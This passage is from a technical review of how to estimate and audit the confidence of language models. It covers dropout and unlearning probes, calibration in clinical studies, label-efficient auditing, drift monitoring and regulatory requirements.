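Dropout improved on the ordinary probe in 11 of the 12 settings and unlearning in 10. Nearly all of the gain came from calibration. Averaged over the settings, ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.258 with dropout and 0.310 with unlearning, while AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.586 with dropout and 0.570 with unlearning. For Llama on GPQA, with the probe applied after the answer, dropout cut ECE from 0.551 to 0.179 but lowered AUROC from 0.685 to 0.624.

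Most of the improved probes are still poor. Only three of the 24 probes from weakened copies beat a(1 − a), all of them on MMLU-Pro. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody can know the accuracy a on hard questions without labelling some. But always stating 0.5 requires no labels and scores 0.25, and only six of the 24 probes beat that. A deployed probe also has to handle easy questions, though, where always stating 0.5 would do very badly.

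GPQA can show large changes in calibration but not small ones. With 198 questions in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.08. The fall in ECE from 0.551 to 0.179 is far too large to be chance, but the three Phi-4 probes that read before the answer have practically the same ECE (0.250, 0.236 and 0.231). An AUROC on so few questions has a standard error of about 0.05, so Llama's drop from 0.685 to 0.624 could be chance.

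Llama is also an odd model to test on GPQA, because its accuracy there was about the 25% expected from guessing. Always stating a confidence of 0.25 would have beaten all of its probes. MMLU-Pro is the better test, because the models' accuracy ranged from 37% to 68% and the test used over 2,000 questions.

### The cost on easy questions

Strong models can answer most questions they are asked, so a probe must still give reliable confidence estimates on them. Hager and colleagues tested this on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that the three models answered with 93% to 98% accuracy.

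| Model | Probe reads | Brier, ordinary | Brier, unlearning | Brier, dropout | ECE, ordinary | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Before answer | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.107 |
| Llama | After answer | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.054 | 0.199 |
| Phi-4 | Before answer | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.267 |
| Phi-4 | After answer | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.181 |
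| Gemma | Before answer | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.117 |
| Gemma | After answer | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.014 |

The paper's text says that a probe trained with artificial uncertainty matches or beats the ordinary one in every setting. That is true only if you pick the better of the two methods, dropout and unlearning, for each setting. Dropout made the Brier score worse in five of the six settings. Unlearning made it worse in only one, although its two Phi-4 rows are identical on all three measures, which suggests a copying error.

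Dropout makes the probe underconfident. Phi-4 answered 97.9% of these questions correctly, but the dropout probe applied before the answer had an average confidence of only 0.71 to 0.75, judging by its ECE. With a strict confidence threshold, it would send many correct answers to a person for checking.

Whether dropout is worth using therefore depends on how many hard questions users ask. Brier scores are averages, so the score for a mix of questions can be calculated from the scores on each benchmark. For Llama, with the probe reading after the answer, dropout beats the ordinary probe once more than about 15% of the questions are like MMLU-Pro and the rest are like ARC. For Phi-4 the share is about 37%. A leading model that fails on 1% of its users' questions might do better with the ordinary probe, at least by this measure. Unlearning is the safer choice when nobody knows the mix, though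 it takes more computation and needs answers to its 11,679 questions.

### Does induced uncertainty resemble the real kind?

The probes could have improved just by lowering their confidence on everything, without learning anything about uncertainty. The nearly unchanged AUROC fits that explanation. Hager and colleagues themselves compare the method to recalibration after the fact.

A general lowering of confidence can't fully explain Llama's results. A probe's average confidence can't differ from the model's accuracy by more than the ECE, so the dropout probe, when reading after the answer, must have averaged at least 0.73 on ARC and at most 0.43 on GPQA. It therefore separated easy questions from hard ones, even if it ranked answers within each set no better than before. Phi-4's results are less clear because its dropout probe, which averaged 0.80 to 0.84 on ARC, may have averaged as much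 as 0.79 on GPQA, where the model was right only 55% of the time.

The probe in the unlearning experiment is unlikely to have just learned that science questions usually get wrong answers. That shortcut could have helped it do well, because the copy unlearned science questions but not common-sense ones, and it would have lowered the probe's confidence on GPQA and MMLU-Pro for a bad reason. But it would also have lowered confidence on ARC, which is all science, and unlearning left calibration there mostly intact.

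Hager and colleagues also fitted probes to 1,000 questions that people had marked as ambiguous or clear, without weakening any model. These probes improved the Brier score in all eight settings with Llama or Gemma and worsened it in all four with Phi-4. The improvements suggest that a probe can learn to detect gaps in knowledge without being trained on genuine gaps. For Gemma, when the probes were read before the answer, they beat both dropout and unlearning on both sets of questions, including GPQA, where they scored 0.257 against 0.585 for dropout.

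On average, the ambiguous questions gave about 60% of the improvement that dropout did. Their AUROC was lower, at 0.546, so they seem to have worked mainly by reducing confidence. I would guess that much of dropout's gain also comes from reducing confidence, though dropout keeps more of the ranking.

It also matters which layers receive the dropout. Applying it to Llama's MLP layers instead of its attention layers raised the Brier score on GPQA from 0.267 to 0.550 before the answer, and from 0.227 to 0.242 after it. The paper suggests that noise looks more like real uncertainty if it enters earlier and the model then processes it normally. However, attention and MLP layers alternate throughout these models, so noise in the attention layers doesn't enter much earlier.

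Another worry is that dropout leaves traces of its own. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) applied dropout to one of two sentences and asked eight models which one it was. All eight could identify the sentence at high enough dropout rates. Llama-3.1-8B began to do so just above a rate of 0.06 and could still answer simple questions at 0.46. Hager and colleagues used a rate of 0.16 on the same model, though only in the attention layers.

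If the model can detect the disturbance, a probe on its activations probably can too. Dropout was on for every question in the fitting set, so its presence alone couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. But the random zeros do more harm on some questions than on others, and a probe might learn to measure that harm, which is absent in the original model. Comparing the probe with one fitted to the original model's own errors on hard questions would test this, but the published experiments don't include that comparison.

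Even a probe that learned to detect real uncertainty might not work on harder questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for true and false statements transferred well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whatever the prompt. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input for probes, including some on Gemma-3-12B. Raw activations, which Hager and colleagues use, were among the best on familiar questions but lost much of their advantage on new datasets. Simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, transferred better. It would be easy to test combining these summaries with a weakened copy.

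Hager and colleagues expect the method to become more useful as models grow. To compare models at equal accuracy, they used 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. The ordinary probe's Brier score rose with model size, while the scores of the probes from weakened copies stayed fairly steady. But the models have 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters and come from different developers, so the trend may have nothing to do with size. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent test of the method or tried it on a much larger model.

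### Other ways to create or borrow mistakes

An earlier method from image recognition degrades the input instead of the model. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added noise to labelled images at ten levels, chosen so that accuracy fell steadily to chance, and fitted standard calibration methods to the noisy images. They then tested on types of distortion not used in fitting. Fitting on noisy images lowered the average ECE of isotonic regression on all 11 networks, from 0.176 to 0.049 on one of them, and improved temperature scaling on nine. Adding noise to an image doesn't change its correct label, and the mistakes come from the same model that people will use.

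Text has no exact equivalent of image noise, but distracting sentences come close. *CaliDist* (2026) adds misleading statements to a question and adjusts the model's confidence based on how robust its answer is to them. If the model changes its answer easily, the answer was probably weakly supported. However, if the model has firmly learned something false, its answer would stay the same despite the distraction, just as it does under repeated sampling.

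Other researchers generate difficult material directly. In *Autodata* (2026), AI agents write questions that a weak model gets wrong and a strong one gets right. These questions could supply errors from the weak model but few from the strong one, which is the model short of errors. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) builds statements about invented entities, whose names come from a program that imitates the letter patterns of real names. Any definite answer about such an entity is wrong, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. But a probe trained on them might only learn to spot strange names.

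Researchers can also get wrong answers without making the questions harder. *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) gives a model a question with its right answer and tells it to invent a wrong one. This produces any number of labelled errors, all on easy questions. But the model writes these answers under an instruction to be wrong, whereas the dangerous errors in use are the ones it treats as true.

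Training the probe on another model's errors may be the most practical alternative. Hager and colleagues rejected weaker models because their activations differ, but researchers can run a weaker model's answers through the stronger model and use the stronger model's activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this with probes that flag made-up names, dates and citations. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B trained on text by Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own text. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) extends the idea by training a single model on eight sets of marked answers to predict whether an answer is correct.

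A probe trained on a weaker model's mistakes may not detect a strong model's own. The strong model's activations may differ on the weaker model's mistakes because the strong model can produce the right answer, and the probe could learn to detect that difference. The difference may be absent when the strong model makes its own mistake. Obeso and colleagues found some evidence of this, since their detectors did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Their labels, which came from a language model with web search, are also noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

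## Using and auditing confidence where errors are costly

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. For example, Zollo and colleagues imagine a mathematics tutor on a phone that either answers a pupil's question or refers it to a teacher. The cost rule sets the threshold at 0.98 if a mistake is 50 times as bad as a referral.

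### Accuracy against the share answered

Two numbers describe how a threshold t performs. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a model for choosing among fixed options, gives formulas equivalent to these:

coverage(t) = (1/N) Σ 1[C_i ≥ t]

risk(t) = Σ 1[C_i ≥ t] (1 − Z_i) / Σ 1[C_i ≥ t]

Here N is the number of cases, and 1[C_i ≥ t] is 1 if answer i reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Calculating both numbers at every threshold gives a curve of accuracy against coverage, the share of cases answered. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually raises accuracy.

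Researchers often report single points on this curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares P(True) with length-averaged token probability for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, the error rate was 27.1% with P(True) and 36.9% with token probability. With errors limited to 10%, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions using P(True) and 0.9% using token probability. The second comparison is more useful to someone with a fixed error limit.

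Drawing the curve requires labels, and anyone who has the curve can use it to pick a threshold even if the confidences are badly calibrated. Without labels, a user has to trust that answers with a confidence of at least 0.98 are wrong at most 2% of the time.

### Why an average error of 0.05 says little about a threshold of 0.98

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over all answers, and few of them may be near the threshold, so a model with an ECE of only 0.05 can still be poorly calibrated there. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.99 and 9,000 answers a confidence of 0.70.

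| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at confidence 0.99 | 990 of 1,000 | 890 of 1,000 |
| Correct at confidence 0.70 | 5,800 of 9,000 | 5,900 of 9,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cost of errors above the threshold | 1,000 | 11,000 |

Referring the top 1,000 cases to a person would cost 2,000, so using the threshold saves money with model A and loses a lot with model B. Yet the two models have the same accuracy, the same ECE and the same calibration component of the Brier score (0.0028). With the same ECE of 0.05, as few as 49% of the top 1,000 answers could be right if the other 9,000 were perfectly calibrated. A buyer therefore needs to know the error rate among answers above the threshold and how many labelled answers it is based on.

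### Evidence from medicine and child protection

Studies of language models in healthcare have rarely measured calibration. Bedi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 519 such studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Hedna and colleagues note that 95.4% of them measured accuracy and 1.2%, or about six, measured calibration. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review from September 2026, still found calibration results in only a minority of studies.

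Older models' stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions based on medical licensing exams. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o, which had one of the widest gaps, averaged 64.4% and 59.0%.

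Newer models look better calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 exam questions in each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average ECE, 0.060, and GPT-4o the highest, 0.127. The average by specialty ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. But with 100 questions per specialty, chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.04.

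A model that always states 0.8 and is right 90% of the time is underconfident, and its ECE is 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write.

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested selective prediction. Their AI agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and made a diagnosis in 551 cases based on hospital records. The researchers ran each case several times and scored how similar the diagnoses were in meaning. The agent kept cases where this consistency score was at least 0.90 and referred the rest to a clinician.

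| Rule for keeping a case | Cases kept | Errors among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 551 | 52 | 90.6% |
| Consistency ≥ 0.90, three runs | 285 | 7 | 97.5% |
| Consistency ≥ 0.90, five runs | 272 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Consistency ≥ 0.90, ten runs | 255 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Token probability ≥ 0.98 | 124 | 3 | 97.6% |

With five runs, the score would have sent clinicians 49 of the 52 errors, which is impressive for a method that needs no labels. But with three errors in 272 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.8%. Only the ten-run version had few enough errors to put the rate below 2% with 95% confidence, and that confidence is slightly overstated because the researchers tried several settings on the same cases. Some of the errors may also have been in the records. In one case, the agent's diagnosis matched the radiology report, but the hospital's coding system had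 no code for that condition.

The consistency score measures similarity, so a value of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.85, replacing the software that compares meanings raised the share of cases kept from 62.6% to 73.9% but did not improve accuracy. On a harder set of published case reports, the highest accuracy at any threshold tested was 89.9%, with 32% of cases kept. A hospital would therefore need labels from its own cases to set the threshold.

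Other clinical tests were less encouraging. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement between samples and found that leading models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok.

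*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* had better results with a model fine-tuned for one task. It withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, only six of which were correct. However, 22 of the other 982 predictions were wrong, an error rate of 2.24%. At the costs used above, those errors and the 18 referrals would cost 2,236 in total, more than the 2,000 it would cost to refer every case.

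Averages can also hide harm to particular patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can be harmful for under-represented conditions even when overall calibration error looks small. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent was less accurate for older patients, who are often already at higher risk.

In child protection, *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* simulated a system that refers uncertain cases to a human counsellor. One small model's accuracy reached 100% when it referred the least certain 53.6% of cases, but this assumes that counsellors never make mistakes. If they were right 90% of the time, the combined accuracy would be 94.6%.

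### How people respond to confidence and to referrals

People often judge a model's answers by features other than its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

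Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. In a simulation, matching the wording to the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the model's accuracy. It didn't make their own answers more accurate, probably because most of them didn't know enough about the subjects to correct the model.

Confidence scores don't always change people's decisions. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

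With practice, people can correct for a badly calibrated system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the AI was less accurate at higher confidence, participants' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of the participants never learned the pattern well.

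This is only partly reassuring for users without labels. After every trial, participants found out whether the AI had been right, which is a label. The AI was also wrong half the time, so they had many errors to learn from. If a system is wrong on 1% of cases, there is a 61% chance that 50 cases in a row contain no errors.

Even a correct decision to abstain can affect what people do next. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

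| On conditions where the AI was wrong or withheld | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to establish that difference.

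The result affects the cost rule because the cost of a referral includes the mistakes people make after it. Suppose 30% of referred patients need a treatment and each missed treatment costs 100. An 11-percentage-point rise in missed treatments then adds 3.3 to the average cost of a referral. If that cost was originally estimated at 2, it becomes 5.3, and the best threshold falls from 0.98 to about 0.95. A hospital should therefore measure clinicians' error rate while they use the system, because it may differ from their rate without AI.

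### Auditing a label-free estimate

The most direct way to audit a label-free confidence method is to have experts label a random sample of the cases it handles in use. The experts shouldn't see the method's confidence, because it could influence their judgement. They should set the marking rules in advance, including how to treat ambiguous questions.

A simple random sample contains few of the answers that matter most. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a month and gives 20,000 of them a confidence of at least 0.98. A random sample of 2,000 would include only about 400 of these. The auditor can instead label 1,500 answers with confidence of at least 0.98 and 500 with lower confidence, choosing at random within each group.

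| Group | Cases | Labelled | Errors found | Error rate | Weight per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above 0.98 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% | 13.3 |
| Below 0.98 | 80,000 | 500 | 60 | 12% | 160 |

Each label is weighted by the number of cases in its group divided by the number labelled in that group. The estimated total number of errors is 9 × 13.3 + 60 × 160 = 9,720, or 9.7% of all cases. Without the weights, the 69 errors in 2,000 labels would give an estimate of 3.5%, which is too low because the sample contains too many high-confidence answers.

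With nine errors above the threshold, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate there is below about 1%. That meets a 2% limit but not a 0.1% limit. By the 3/n rule, meeting the 0.1% limit takes 3,000 labelled answers with no errors. If the auditor uses these labels to move the threshold, they need a fresh sample to test the new one fairly.

Rejecting a bad method usually takes fewer labels than confirming a good one. Suppose an auditor checks 100 answers chosen at random from those given a confidence of 0.98 and finds six errors. If 98% of such answers were correct, the chance of finding six or more errors would be only about 1.5%.

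### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

An automatic grader can check every case cheaply, but its mistakes would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of expert labels to remove this bias. Let G be 1 if the grader accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and let Z be the expert's label. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, the estimated accuracy is

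â = (1/N) Σ G_i + (1/n) Σ (Z_j − G_j)

The first term is the grader's estimate from the unlabelled cases. The second is its average error on the labelled cases. If both sets are random samples from the same population, and the grader wasn't trained on these labels, the combined estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor.

Suppose a grader marks 92% of 20,000 unlabelled answers as correct. Experts then label another 500 answers. They mark 465 as correct, and the grader marks 455. The estimated accuracy is 0.92 + (465 − 455)/500 = 94%.

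The precision depends on how often the grader and the experts disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20 of the 500 answers, with the grader wrongly rejecting 15 and wrongly accepting five. The standard error is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 20,000 + 0.0396 / 500) ≈ 0.009

where 0.0396 is the variance of Z − G. The 500 expert labels alone would give a standard error of 0.011, so the grader's help is worth nearly 300 extra labels.

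The method can make the estimate less precise when errors are rare. If 1% of the answers above a threshold are wrong and the grader disagrees with experts on 4% of them, using the grader roughly doubles the standard error. A later version, PPI++, multiplies G in both terms of the formula by a weight estimated from the data, so that an unhelpful grader has little effect on the estimate. Graders for medical cases may often be too inaccurate to help. Zhang and colleagues' automatic grader agreed with a panel of physicians on 92.3% of 181 cases, which is good enough to compare models but not to measure a 1% error rate.

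A label-free confidence score C can replace G. The first term is then the method's predicted accuracy, and the second uses the labels to correct it. The better the score separates right answers from wrong ones, the more labels this saves. Judging by the Brier scores in Zollo and colleagues' tests, BASC-L would save perhaps 5% to 10% of the labels, and self-consistency measured from 100 samples would save about a quarter.

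If the auditor has oversampled high-confidence answers, the calculation should be done separately in each group and the results weighted by group size.

### Monitoring for drift

An audit describes the cases and the system as they were at the time. The patients, the questions or the correct answers may change later, and so may the model, the prompt or the documents the model searches. A new model version needs a new audit even if its average accuracy is higher.

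A deployer can detect some changes without labels by tracking the mix of topics, the share of answers above the threshold and the average agreement between samples. SECL's Page–Hinkley test, which checks for rising entropy, could also serve as an alarm.

Whether an alarm catches a drop in accuracy can depend on which confidence signal it uses. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the patient's initial history, so that the simulated patient could give unreliable answers, the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Its consistency score also fell sharply, but token probability changed much less, and for pneumonia it rose while accuracy fell. An alarm based on token probability could therefore have missed the problem in those cases.

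No label-free alarm will reliably detect when the correct answers change. If a new study shows that a standard treatment is harmful, a model trained before the study may keep recommending the treatment with the same confidence and consistency. Detecting such changes takes a steady supply of new labels.

Suppose experts label 50 randomly chosen answers from above the threshold each week, and the deployer investigates if there are at least six errors in four weeks. With a true error rate of 1%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of four-week periods. If the rate rises to 5%, the deployer would detect it within four weeks about 94% of the time. If it rises only to 2%, the chance is about 21%, so small increases could go unnoticed for months.

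### Rewordings and negations

Asking the same question in different ways can reveal errors without labels. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions in two wordings, always with a confidence of at least 0.98, and gives opposite answers to 80 of them. One answer in each of those 80 pairs must be wrong, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers, or 4%, are errors, which is at least twice the rate expected at that confidence.

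The two wordings must mean the same thing. Omar and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each of their 655 questions twice, and two physicians compared a 20% sample with the originals to check that the clinical meaning hadn't changed. An auditor could do the same, and it would cost much less than having experts answer every question.

An auditor can test the confidence numbers themselves by adding the negation of each statement, as in the earlier test of Jev. If a model's average confidence is 0.75 for a set of statements and 0.45 for their negations, its average over both sets is 0.60. Exactly half of the combined statements are true, so the model is overconfident by 0.10 on average and its ECE on the combined set is at least 0.10.

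Passing these checks doesn't show that the confidence is right. A model that has learned a false claim may give it a confidence of 0.95 in every wording and give its negation 0.05. A model that always states 0.5 also passes the negation test. These checks are best used before an audit, so that experts don't spend time on a method already known to be wrong.

### What official bodies ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must also state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Article 15 doesn't require calibration, so a supplier could report that a system is 95% accurate without showing whether its confidence scores match its accuracy.

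These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review names medical devices among these products.

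The details of the EU AI Act's requirements are also unsettled. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission still has to specify which requirements it may limit for some AI in regulated products. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists a European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still in development. That standard could include calibration tests even though the Act doesn't mention them.

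In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and for subgroups of patients. A confidence interval shows how precisely a study measured the device's overall performance, not how likely a particular answer is to be right. The guidance is not legally binding, so it doesn't require calibration either.

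The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations show that a system is valid and reliable, document the limits of that evidence and monitor the system in use. An organisation could use a calibration audit for all three purposes, but the framework doesn't require one. A hospital that wants evidence of calibration will usually have to demand it in the purchase contract or collect it itself.
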